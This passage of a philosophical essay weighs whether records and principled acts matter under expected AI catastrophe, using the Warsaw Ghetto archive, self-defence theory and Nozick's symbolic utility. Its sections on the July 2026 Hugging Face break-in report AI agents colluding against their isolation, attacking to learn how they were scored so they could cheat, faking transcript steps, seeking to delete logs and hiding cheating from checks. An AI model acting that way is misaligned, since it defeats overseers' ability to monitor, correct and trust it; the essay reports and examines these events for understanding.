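He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that would produce results too late. If his timeline is right, they should change course at once. But being too sure about one's outs is dangerous, because if he is wrong by several years, they will have dropped slower work that could have mattered more. He still wants some technical researchers to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence does come soon.

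### Do people try less hard?

The debate under the two 2022 posts gives only thin, mixed evidence of how readers reacted. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered. The researcher blamed Yudkowsky's constant message that "all your plans will fail". That complaint is about the forecast and how often he repeated it, so a more cheerful slogan might not have helped much. But one reader said that Yudkowsky's post, together with a report on an unsolved alignment problem, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts were handling it. Another said that the same experience had led them to reorganise their life.

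These reports come from people who cared enough to comment, most of them soon after reading the post. Anyone who lost heart and moved on to other work had little reason to comment, so the reports probably undercount discouragement. Almost everyone also read the phrase and the forecast together, so it is hard to know which one affected them. Separating the two effects would require giving similar readers the same grim estimate in different words and checking some months later who was still working on the problem.

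People who announce that they are giving up sometimes mean less than the words suggest. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) describes how he decided in 2001, at 19, to devote his life to protecting the world from superintelligent AI, after discussing it online with Yudkowsky. He worked on it on nights and weekends, wrote about alignment, and then spent several years on a philosophy book that he hoped would help other researchers. In November 2026 he announced that he was giving up.

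He gives several reasons. He had suffered his fourth concussion in July and hadn't fully recovered, and he had taken on more responsibility at his job. He also thought the most useful work was now in policy and politics, which he had always avoided. But he still believes the world needs saving from AI and that people can save it. He has given up only on "saving the world on my own", and he points out that no single person saved the ozone layer or stopped acid rain. He still writes to and calls his political representatives.

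So Worley has stopped seeing himself as a hero and abandoned a large personal project, but he hasn't abandoned the goal. He has probably reduced his effort too, and a movement would get less done if everyone in it did the same. But his case is poor evidence that the phrase makes people quit, because neither dignity nor near-certain doom is among his reasons, and he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky was in 2022.

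nonplus (2026), in *I won't be able to avert catastrophe*, sounds much closer to despair. The writer feels like a man in a small boat pushing at a huge tanker with a stick, and says of this helplessness that "it makes me want to give up". Anger, panic and grief come up as well, including grief about children the writer may never have. But the post opens with the thought that no amount of work, intelligence or pain will let this one person prevent the catastrophe. Someone could feel that way while thinking humanity had a fair chance, because almost nobody can personally turn a tanker.

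Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Worley's post, replies to this feeling. If nothing he does matters, he says, then it doesn't matter if he gives up either, so he might as well keep taking steps in the right direction. But by the same reasoning it wouldn't matter if he carried on, and carrying on takes time that Ruby would rather spend with his daughter. The argument works best for things that take very little time, such as Worley's phone calls. Nesov seems to see this, because he distinguishes working on something full time from keeping at it in the background.

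## Can an act be worth doing when it cannot succeed?

Most of the fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto did not expect to save their own lives. Their resistance is a problem for the success condition, a principle about self-defence that many philosophers accept. Under this principle, a person may harm an attacker only if doing so has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. That makes sense in war, where a hopeless fight kills people and gains nothing. But it seems to imply that the fighters did wrong when they shot at the men who had come to kill them.

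The philosopher Daniel Statman set out this puzzle in 2008, and Hereth (2022) quotes his argument at length in *Honorable Survivors*. Statman wrote that, under the success condition, the fighters "were not morally justified in killing the Germans", at least not in self-defence, because they were not fighting for their lives. He called this conclusion shocking. Almost everyone would agree, but *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews the objections that a number of rabbis made to the uprising and to its place in Israel's national story.

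Part of the puzzle comes from describing the uprising as more hopeless than it was. Thousands of people in the bunkers still hoped to live, and any delay gave them a little more time. Husak (2018) argues in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* that real victims can hardly ever know that resistance will prevent nothing. They may reasonably hope that it will spare somebody later, and even a 1% chance of that seems enough to let them try.

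Husak imagines a case without this hope. An attacker is slowly killing an innocent woman, who can scratch his arm but knows that this won't slow him down or protect anyone in future. Husak thinks nearly everyone would still say she may scratch him. If she may not, he argues, a friend standing nearby who also can't stop the killing would have to refuse to help her, and perhaps even hold her back. Attackers would also gain more protection the harder they were to stop. These consequences are hard to accept, so the success condition needs either an exception or a different idea of success.

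### Honour as the thing defended

Statman counted the defence of honour as a form of success. He argued that such an attacker threatens the victim's honour as well as their life by treating them as an object. Victims who fight back show the attacker, themselves and anyone who may hear of it that they are not objects, which defends their honour even if they die. On this view, the Warsaw fighters did succeed in defending their honour. Statman first says that resistance of this kind necessarily succeeds, but later says only that it almost necessarily does.

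This fits Ringelblum's remark that the fighters wanted the most honourable death possible. But if determined resistance almost always protects honour, the success condition will almost never rule out resistance, and some other principle has to set the limits.

Men used to kill each other in duels over honour, so a theory that permits killing to defend honour needs to rule out killing over insults. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, quotes Statman's safeguard that when a threat to honour accompanies a threat to someone's property, body or life, the response should be proportionate to that underlying harm, not to the offence. Under this rule, a victim may kill a would-be murderer but only shove back someone who shoves them. An insult alone involves no underlying harm, so it would presumably justify very little.

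Helen Frowe defends a version of Statman's view but sets a lower limit on the harm a victim may inflict to defend their honour. She argues that being treated as something others may harm is less bad than suffering the harm itself. Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability*, also finds it implausible that anyone may kill merely to defend their honour, though they might be allowed to break an attacker's leg. Such a limit helps avoid justifying duels, but it might also mean that Statman's defence no longer covers the Warsaw fighters, who did kill.

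Bowen doubts that physical harm is a good measure of the threat to honour. He imagines a bigot who plans to flick a woman's ear because he thinks people of her race deserve less consideration. The flick would barely hurt her, but the contempt behind it is serious.

Bowen also asks when the damage to honour happens. In one of Frowe's examples, a woman cannot stop a much stronger man from raping her, but she could break his wrist. By then he has already treated her as an object, so Bowen thinks she would be affirming her honour after a violation, not preventing one. If so, she could also affirm it by breaking his wrist in a bar the next day, which looks more like revenge. Statman accepted that people can restore their honour afterwards, while Frowe is less sure.

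Hereth objects that if the woman has to break the man's wrist to keep her honour, then a woman who froze would lose hers, and so would most of the Jews of Warsaw, who did not fight. Hereth finds this repugnant. But if people keep their honour whether or not they fight, they don't need violence to protect it, and self-defence normally allows only as much force as a person needs. Statman rejects this criticism in *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense*, arguing that victims who resist partly defend themselves by protecting their honour.

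Statman can probably answer the charge of insulting those who did not fight. Fighting could affirm a person's worth without inaction taking any away, just as laying flowers on a grave honours the dead but staying at home doesn't dishonour them. He would find it harder to explain why the affirmation has to hurt somebody. Bowen gives the example of Gandhi's followers, who met the brutality of British soldiers peacefully during the Salt March. Statman thinks someone like Gandhi has stopped caring about honour altogether. Bowen thinks this misses the point, because people who can affirm their worth without violence ought to do so.

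Oyneg Shabes makes Bowen's question more pressing, because people in the same ghetto were affirming their worth by writing. The fighters' message did reach the Germans, while the archive's members had to hide theirs. But it seems strange to justify killing SS men by the value of sending them a message.

Øverland looks at the attacker instead. Someone who culpably sets out to kill has a weaker claim to protection, so the victim needs less reason to hurt them. This seems the most convincing explanation of why the fighters did no wrong, but it doesn't cover what they achieved.

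Husak tries to explain that. He doubts that honour is the right good, because a victim might scratch her attacker out of sheer hatred and still do nothing wrong. He suggests that by resisting she puts into practice the principle that good should not yield to evil. If this has value, he thinks much of it is impersonal, meaning that it makes the world better even if it benefits no particular person. Readers who don't already see value in such resistance will find little here to persuade them, and Husak himself warns that claims about intrinsic value often only restate the judgement they are supposed to support.

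### A testament that nobody found

The success condition restricts violence, so it hardly applies to people who only write. They don't have to justify injuring anyone, and can ask whether writing is worth the time and danger.

Suppose a woman in the ghetto wrote a testament in August 1942. She asked readers to remember her family, described what the Germans had done to them, and put the pages in a box that nobody ever found. Such testaments may well have existed, since Kassow thinks part of what Oyneg Shabes buried that month is lost.

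Her testament failed as a message, but it was still reasonable to write. Statman distinguishes between a success condition that requires actual success and one that requires only a reasonable belief that the act will succeed, and the same distinction helps here. She had grounds for at least a small hope, because searchers did find other boxes from the same month. An hour's work and a sheet of paper were little to give for a small chance of a reader, although the Germans might have killed her for writing it.

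Ordinary reasons therefore largely explain why she wrote. But they can't show that she achieved anything, and she would no longer have them if she were sure that nobody would ever read her words. She would then need an expressive reason, which is based on what an act stands for or affirms rather than what it brings about.

*Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill, 1991; first published in 1979) considers people who protest against an injustice with no reasonable hope of changing it. Some observers admire them, while others think they are taking a foolish risk and suspect them of a self-righteous wish to be, or look, morally "pure". Hill argues that people can reasonably want to dissociate themselves from an evil even when doing so changes nothing.

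This reason is strongest for people whom others might count among the wrongdoers. According to *desert and dissociation*, a person who fails to dissociate from wrongdoing can become complicit in it. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) describes a company where many people know about negligence or crime and say nothing. An engineer who thinks his AI company's work could kill everyone has this kind of reason to leave, even if he knows the company will replace him within a month.

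Hill's idea fits the woman with the testament much less well than it fits Gustawa Jarecka, because nobody could have mistaken the woman for an accomplice. Jarecka typed for the Jewish council, which carried out German orders, while secretly helping the archive. Her "will to justify one's life" may have included a wish not to be just a part of that office. If her papers had been lost, nobody could have told her apart from a colleague who typed and kept quiet, but she would still have refused to go along, and on Hill's account that refusal seems to be the achievement.

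Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, gives a more general account. In standard decision theory, an act's value depends on its likely effects. Nozick adds that an act can also have value because of what it symbolises. If it stands for something a person cares about, it takes on some of that thing's value, which he calls symbolic utility.

In his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick made symbolic utility part of a rule for choosing. People should pick the act with the greatest decision-value, which is a weighted sum:

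*DV* = *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*S*

Here *C* is the value of what the act may cause, counting each result in proportion to its probability. *E* is the value of what the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it. *S* is the symbolic utility, and the three *w*s are the weights the person gives to *C*, *E* and *S*.

Nozick keeps symbolic utility separate because it doesn't follow the probabilities, so "having written a testament" isn't just one more good result under *C*. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may have none of the goal's symbolic value rather than a tenth of it, or it may have a meaning of its own, such as courage. Yudkowsky's dignity points differ because he measures them by changes in the odds. Other philosophers have asked how far symbolic utility departs from standard theory. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) finds something similar in a 1926 essay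 by Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of that theory.

Writing the lost testament may have stood for still being an observer and a judge, or for belonging to a human community that the Germans had not destroyed. If so, on Nozick's account, the act had that value when she wrote, whatever later happened to the box. Nozick thinks people can even achieve symbolically what they cannot achieve in fact. That may be the best way to understand Milejkowski, the ghetto doctor who addressed his preface partly to colleagues who were already dead.

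But the account is too broad, because it applies equally well to a compulsive hand-washer for whom washing symbolizes getting rid of guilt. Nozick admits that symbolic meanings can be bad and that he has no general way to tell the bad ones from the good. We can use his theory to explain why the woman found it worthwhile to write, but not to judge whether she was right.

In *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008), Jeffrey Blustein argues that bearing witness affirms the moral standing of the victims, as people whom it was wrong to treat this way. The murderers acted as if the victims had no such standing, and the woman's testament contradicts them. Because the purpose of bearing witness is to affirm the victims' standing, it is harder to accuse her of wanting to look pure.

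Blustein's idea also helps explain why a testament should be true. A moving but invented story might have as much symbolic value for its author, but it would do nothing for the people who actually died. Ringelblum seems to have felt this strongly when he compared himself to a scribe who could spoil a whole scroll with one mistake.

On this view, the lost testament achieved something real but modest. In it, the woman acknowledged her family's moral standing, which the Germans denied but could not remove. An acknowledgement nobody hears is worth less than a public one, and someone might object that it isn't worth much. But people also keep promises to the dead and tend graves that nobody else visits, and few of us think this is pointless.

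Blustein's account seems to best fit most of the testaments, which are largely about other people. Even so, a request that goes unanswered has failed, and having an expressive reason to make it doesn't make up for that. Nachum Grzywacz asked his readers to remember his name, and if his pages had rotted in the ground, hardly anyone would know it now.

### When does it become an excuse?

People who think an act is worth doing whatever happens have less reason to look for one that works. This makes expressive reasons rather dangerous, because they appeal most to people who are exhausted or frightened, and who may therefore misjudge whether a better chance remains.

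The Warsaw ghetto fighters had prepared no refuges outside the ghetto. Their idea of an honourable death had probably kept them from making a plan that could have saved more of them.

Nozick's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman in the ghetto can spend an evening either writing her testament or looking for a hiding place for her daughter. She gives the testament a 2% chance of finding a reader and values that outcome at 100, so its causal value is 2. Its symbolic value to her is 30. The search has a 5% chance of saving her daughter's life, which she values at 1,000, so its causal value is 50. For simplicity, suppose the search has no symbolic value and the evidential terms are zero.

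If she gives the causal and symbolic terms a weight of 1 each, the search scores 50 and the testament 32. If she gives the symbolic term a weight of 2, the testament scores 62 and the search still scores 50, so she stays at home and writes. This result is clearly wrong, but the formula alone doesn't rule it out. A real mother would also see the search as an act of love, and people who feel torn between meaning and results may have overlooked how much meaning the effective option has.

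Nozick warns against acts that have terrible consequences but mean so much to people that they do them anyway. He says a rational person would look for something that means almost as much and does less damage. When people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they claim, he thinks they are probably doing it for what it symbolises. Sometimes they even refuse to look at the evidence. He gives the example of anti-drug measures, some of which may survive because they symbolise reducing drug use, whether or not they reduce it. His main advice is to keep track of which reasons are symbolic and not mistake them for causal ones.

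These texts suggest a working test, which is whether the act displaces a better chance of success and whether the person would drop it if a better chance appeared. None of the philosophers puts it in quite this form.

The question of whether the act displaces other efforts comes from the debate on self-defence. Husak adapts Seth Lazar's analysis, in which a harmful act is necessary only if no less harmful act is at least as likely to achieve the goal. An expressive act that injures nobody can still do harm by using up time, money or courage that people needed for something else. The question of whether someone would ever drop the act comes from Nozick's warning sign, since a person who would never drop it is no longer responding to evidence.

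Oyneg Shabes does fairly well on both. Its members' work used little that the fighters needed, and when the group learned about Chełmno, it shifted much of its effort from social history to warnings. Yudkowsky's definition of dignity includes the test, because an act that displaces a better chance lowers the odds of survival and so loses dignity points. His remark about how humanity will look on its tombstone doesn't rule out such acts.

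Applied too strictly, though, the test would forbid almost everything except the search for a way out. A father could not spend his last evening with his children if there were a tiny chance of buying a work card somewhere. Nozick rejects the view that symbolic value must always come after causal value.

Husak also distinguishes acting irrationally from acting impermissibly. In a variation on his case, the woman could escape in perfect safety but stays to scratch her attacker and dies. He says this may be plainly irrational, but he is strongly tempted to think she does nothing impermissible. Someone who fails the test may therefore have been foolish without doing anything wrong.

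It also matters who is harmed. A man who gives up his own slim chance of escape to finish a testament mostly harms himself, but a parent who gives up a child's chance of escape for the same purpose has much more to justify. Øverland similarly argues that a real prospect of success matters more in war than in private self-defence, because taking up arms usually kills innocent people.

Answering the questions honestly is the hardest part. Someone who is sure that everything is lost will say that documenting takes the place of no better chance, and will sincerely promise to take one if it comes. Whether they are still looking for one is more revealing. Gela Seksztajn evidently was, because she applied for a workshop job seven weeks after she wrote her testament.

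## Who could read a record of an AI catastrophe?

Gela Seksztajn left her pictures to a Jewish museum she expected somebody to build after the war. Someone who expects AI to kill every human can't make a bequest like that. But an AI catastrophe might stop well short of extinction, or people might prevent it, and then a record could have ordinary readers. Its use to them would depend on how much they could still change.

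### People who can still act

Nearly everything written about AI systems escaping control is for readers alive today. One of the most detailed records concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them on a test, so that they could cheat.

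OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. METR could say whether the removals hid anything important, and it said they hid nothing important beyond what it had pointed out. METR also admits that some of its decisions about the draft were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. The chroniclers of the Łódź ghetto had accepted similar limits on what they wrote, in far greater danger.

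Within two weeks, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited the investigation in a letter of 9 September to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked why the investigators had received data for only a limited period and whether OpenAI had refused them anything. Other researchers had meanwhile found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal wanted a list of every such incident, and he used the case to argue for his bill to make outside audits compulsory. The investigation also informed OpenAI's analysis, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

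These effects are modest and don't show that anyone is safer. But the investigators had an advantage that Oyneg Shabes lacked in 1942, when nobody willing to listen to its reports could stop the deportation trains. OpenAI controls its own experiments, and American senators can at least question the company and pass laws.

Resignation statements have reached far more people, though with much less detail. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, warning that "the world is in peril", his statement got about one million views in the first 48 hours. Within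 two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

Lichtenberg cautions that public opinion had turned against data centres that spring, so Coxon had a readier audience than Sharma. Lichtenberg also mentions what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so the 100 million views are little evidence of whether Coxon is right.

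His colleagues' reactions are better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". This is ordinary testimony, since he was reporting what he had heard. Three Anthropic researchers publicly backed him, and one, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". They were confirming what people inside the company believe, which is easier to establish than whether the belief is correct.

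Coxon was writing for researchers at the AI companies, who he evidently thought still had a choice, rather than for future readers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his appeal, in which he asks whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

### When a warning becomes evidence

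A warning that fails to prevent harm can still be useful in court. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

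Foreseeability matters most in claims of negligence. A court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this general kind of harm, even if not the details. A dated warning helps answer this if it concerned the same kind of harm and reached the defendant before the harm happened. The defendant then can't easily claim that nobody could have known. If they took no precautions, the warning may also support a claim of gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

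An engineer's memo about a flaw in a test environment would help a court more than a prediction that AI will end the world. Florida's attorney general alleged negligence and gross negligence in a suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. He alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from internal and external experts, Fortune (2026) reports.

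California relies on different laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances, but what OpenAI knew matters there too, because Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public. He points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If it understood the danger all that time, any false reassurance about its safeguards is harder to excuse. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

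OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also mentioned the safeguards OpenAI has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because the company could have foreseen a problem that every lab has identified.

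The date of a warning limits what it can prove. Bonta quotes *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), which Paul Christiano published in September when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. In it, he writes of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The statement came two months after the attack, so it can't show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. But if something worse happens next year, the statement will be an earlier warning from one of the organisation's own directors.

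METR's chronology is more directly relevant to the events of July. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents disabled an internal system, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents began their attack on 11 July. Lawyers can argue about whether OpenAI did enough in those few days, a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

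A drawback of using warnings this way is that a company creates evidence against itself when it writes down its worries, so its lawyers may prefer that it write less. In August a group of 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). That should protect existing documents, but it can't make anyone investigate a problem they would rather not know about.

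### Survivors of a partial catastrophe

Christiano expects that people who build superintelligence without much better alignment will permanently lose control of it, and that "most people could die". He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs. Such a catastrophe could leave survivors. If 99% of eight billion people died, 80 million would be left, roughly the population of Germany.

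Philosophers disagree about how much worse it would be to lose those last 80 million people. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, recounts Derek Parfit's view that the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because extinction would also prevent everything valuable that might have come later. Torres disagrees and thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would cause. For someone keeping a record, however, it matters greatly whether the last one per cent survive, because they could read it.

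They could also use it for everything the members of Oyneg Shabes had in mind. They might want to put the people responsible on trial and remember the dead. The record would become a warning again if they used it to learn how the system had failed before anyone built another.

Most of a record of an AI catastrophe would be digital, and survivors might not have the electricity or working machines to read it. The ghetto archive's papers lay in tin boxes in wet ground for four years, and people could still read many of them without any equipment.

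The systems that caused the disaster might also have altered the evidence. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts it examined contained steps that agents had deliberately faked. These were small experiments and easy to spot. Many agents also wanted to edit or delete the logs of their actions. METR saw none succeed but couldn't rule it out. Some evidence was already gone. When OpenAI replaced the affected system on 6 July, it erased the messages on an earlier board that agents had been using.

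METR's team could read the July agents' reasoning in words, but later investigators may have less to work with. Blumenthal noted in his letter that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers feared its technical changes would make this kind of investigation harder. He asked what the company had done to find out how the changes would affect record-keeping.

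If these problems grew with the systems' abilities, the AI system responsible for a catastrophe might have edited the record left to survivors, or never produced one. Rachel Auerbach collected survivors' testimony because she saw a similar flaw in German documents. The obvious precaution is for people to write down what they see, keep paper copies in several places, and tell somebody else where they are.

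None of this would help much if humans survived under an AI system that controlled what they could read. Their position would resemble that of Rumkowski's chroniclers, except that the AI system could read everything at once.

Survivors would also need practical help. *Plan E for AI Doom*, an essay about what would still be useful if extinction by AI were coming (the E stands for extinction), suggests preparing leaflets, short text messages and recordings that explain how to control pain with few supplies, give psychological first aid and help families find each other. It adds that if humanity survives, this work will have improved emergency preparedness. Like the Warsaw doctors' measurements of hunger, such instructions could help strangers who didn't care who wrote them.

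### Readers who are not human

AI systems already read records about AI. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and it often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The team didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. An AI system also wrote OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), the summary of Coxon's resignation in a public database of AI incidents.

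Some people write to AI systems. Chakrabarti (2025) revised a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, asking future AIs to spare humanity and the living world it depends on. The letter is meant to be included in AI training data, so that an AI is trained on it before gaining the power to replace us.

Chakrabarti mostly appeals to the AI reader's self-interest. An AI that destroyed humanity might later discover a reason to have kept humans alive, and bringing them back would be hard. Its makers might be testing it in a simulation. It might also meet aliens, or another AI, who would judge it by how it had treated weaker creatures. Chakrabarti concedes that the reader will probably already know these arguments and be able to refute them, and calls the letter "quixotic" but perhaps "marginally more dignified".

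The letter is more dignified by Yudkowsky's definition only if it improves humanity's odds of survival. It might improve them very slightly, and writing it takes almost no effort. But a system trained on a plea may not act on it. The agents in the July attack had read the published paper about their test and used it to guess how OpenAI would check for cheating, so they could try to hide theirs.

These letters are also unusual records because they describe no harm that anyone has suffered. Their intended reader is the possible killer, whereas Ringelblum's group hid its papers from the Germans.

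Other proposals are meant for unknown readers. *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* (Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, 2018) suggests storing information about humanity and samples of human DNA beneath the Moon's surface. The intended reader is a later civilisation on Earth, which might take something like 100 million years to appear, so the paper also proposes a large geometric pattern on the lunar surface to attract attention. Ideally the store would include an account of how humanity died, perhaps with a recording that ran until the end. The finders might bring humans back, or at least avoid the same mistake.

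*Plan E for AI Doom* rejects hiding records in the Solar System as a response to extinction by AI. It assumes that a superintelligent AI would spread through the Solar System and could reach anything hidden there. The AI could not catch radio waves that had already left, so the essay proposes sending messages into space for as long as any transmitter works. The messages would teach receivers how to read them, say that humans are sentient and want to be reconstructed, and set out some principles, such as keeping to fair bargains and refusing to blackmail.

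They could also include a report on how alignment failed, covering what people tried and where those attempts failed. The writer wants this mainly to show that humans prefer the truth to good publicity. Ringelblum kept documents that embarrassed his own side for a related reason.

Readers of the essay doubted that anyone would receive the messages. One thought that a transmission would be too faint to read even 10,000 light-years away and that nobody knows where to aim it. The same reader expected the AI's probes to arrive only a few years after a message sent a million light-years, but to do so the probes would have to travel only a few millionths slower than light. At 99% of light speed, they would arrive about 10,000 years after the message.

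Another reader thought the nearest alien civilisation might be 200 million to 2 billion light-years away. This reader imagined a kind civilisation that spanned many galaxies and had built huge receivers to listen for dying species. The reader then asked several language models how much data humans could send it with two years and $10 million. The answers varied wildly, but were usually around 100 gigabytes. Someone else asked a language model and concluded that the plan would take a large share of the world's power.

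A rough calculation shows how the answers could be so far apart. The greatest amount of data a receiver can pick up per second, in bits, is

*R* = *EA* / (4π*d*²*kT* ln 2)

Here *E* is the transmitter's power multiplied by how strongly its antenna concentrates the beam, *A* is the receiver's collecting area, *d* is the distance, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the background noise, say 20 kelvin. The radar on the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, transmitted about one megawatt. Its dish concentrated this by a factor of about 20 million, so *E* was about 20 terawatts.

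| Distance in light-years | Receiver's collecting area | Most data it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 square kilometre | about 90 bits a second, or 0.7 gigabytes in two years |
| 1 billion | 1 square kilometre | one bit every 340 years |
| 1 billion | a disc 13 million kilometres wide | 100 gigabytes in two years |

A disc 13 million kilometres wide would be about nine times as wide as the Sun. Humans couldn't plausibly build one, but perhaps a civilisation that spans galaxies could. The transmitter's electricity might cost only a few million dollars over the two years, but the beam would cover only about one part in 20 million of the sky. Sending an equally strong signal in every direction would take 20 terawatts, which is roughly humanity's total rate of energy use.

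So the plan is affordable only if the listeners have enormous receivers, are already listening, and are in the one small patch of sky the signal is aimed at. The formula also gives an upper limit that real equipment would not quite reach. The essay accepts that signal strength might rule the idea out, and its main aim is to prompt better ones from other people.

Some readers weren't sure they wanted aliens to use the message to rebuild humanity. One saw no value in it and feared that somebody would torture the reconstructed humans. Another thought that sending enough information to make it possible would be one more big gamble. A third doubted that kind aliens would bother, since they would probably know more efficient ways to do good, and suggested using the message to warn them about the approaching AI instead. The warning would help only if the aliens were nicer than the AI.

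Margalit says only that the moral witness hopes for a moral community somewhere, at some time, so an alien one might qualify. But Graber had good reason to believe that the future generations he wrote to would exist, because millions of people outside Poland were raising children. Nobody has comparable evidence that anyone exists to receive a record beamed into space.

### No readers at all

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks what people would still value if they knew that nobody would come after them. He uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He imagines someone who will live a normal span but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks this person would lose interest in many things, such as looking for a cure for cancer.

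Part of their distress would be about friends and relatives who would die young. To exclude that cause, Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no child has been born for many years. Everyone alive can live to old age, but Scheffler expects that apathy and despair would still be common. He suspects that even art, scholarship and everyday pleasures would seem less worthwhile. He concludes that much of what we value depends on other people living after us, and that in some ways the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own.

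Extinction by AI would combine the two scenarios, since it would kill the living and prevent any later generations. The infertility scenario is more useful for thinking about records because it isolates the loss of later readers.

The ghetto testaments fit Scheffler's claim well. Lichtensztajn believed that the Jewish people would survive, Seksztajn expected a museum, and Graber imagined a free socialist world. All three faced their own deaths while relying on what Scheffler calls the afterlife, the survival of other people after one's own death, so their testaments can't show how people would behave without it. John Clyn came closer to that situation, but even he left parchment for a successor.

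The philosopher Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler in the same book, questions whether despair would be reasonable. Scheffler mentions Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. Most people think Alvy is silly. Humanity will presumably die out some day, and we don't think this makes our present activities pointless. Wolf asks why a much earlier end should. She suggests that people might despair at first but could still have good reason to comfort and look after one another, and that this might lead them to rediscover value in other things.

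Harry Frankfurt, another of the four, thought many things would still be valuable because their value never depended on the future. People could still enjoy music, friendship, and the satisfaction of solving a difficult problem, for instance.

These replies seem right about music, but it is less clear that they apply to records. People can enjoy a song while they sing it, but a testament is meant to get someone else to do something later, such as remember a name, which is impossible if no one is left. In this respect, keeping an archive for posterity is more like searching for a cure for cancer. Torres describes a related view, the "unfinished business argument", that extinction is bad partly because it would prevent people from completing projects that take many generations. A history written for later historians to correct and continue is one such project.

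A record could not serve as a warning, evidence or memory once nobody was left to read it. This is the main difference from Warsaw, where strangers could still dig up the archive and learn to read Yiddish.

A record that nobody could read might still have value as affirmation, as a testament nobody found would. Scheffler's argument casts some doubt on this, because people who had lost confidence in nearly everything else might lose confidence in affirmation too. But he is predicting how people would feel, and even if he is right, they could be mistaken about the value of what they no longer cared about. Wolf's comparison with Alvy gives good reason to think they might be.

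Readers would also take time to disappear. In the infertility scenario, the last generation could read each other's books for decades. If an AI catastrophe unfolded over months, people could still show each other what they had written, and a mother's account of her son might matter a great deal to his friends. Until the last day, a diarist could also write for a later self, the reader Margalit suggests for Klemperer.

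Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a continuous recording. A camera left running after everyone had died might produce a more complete account than any diary, but it would achieve nothing if no later civilisation found the recording, because nobody would have been there to choose what to record or to mean anything by it.

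## Does leaving a record, or acting on principle, help people carry on?

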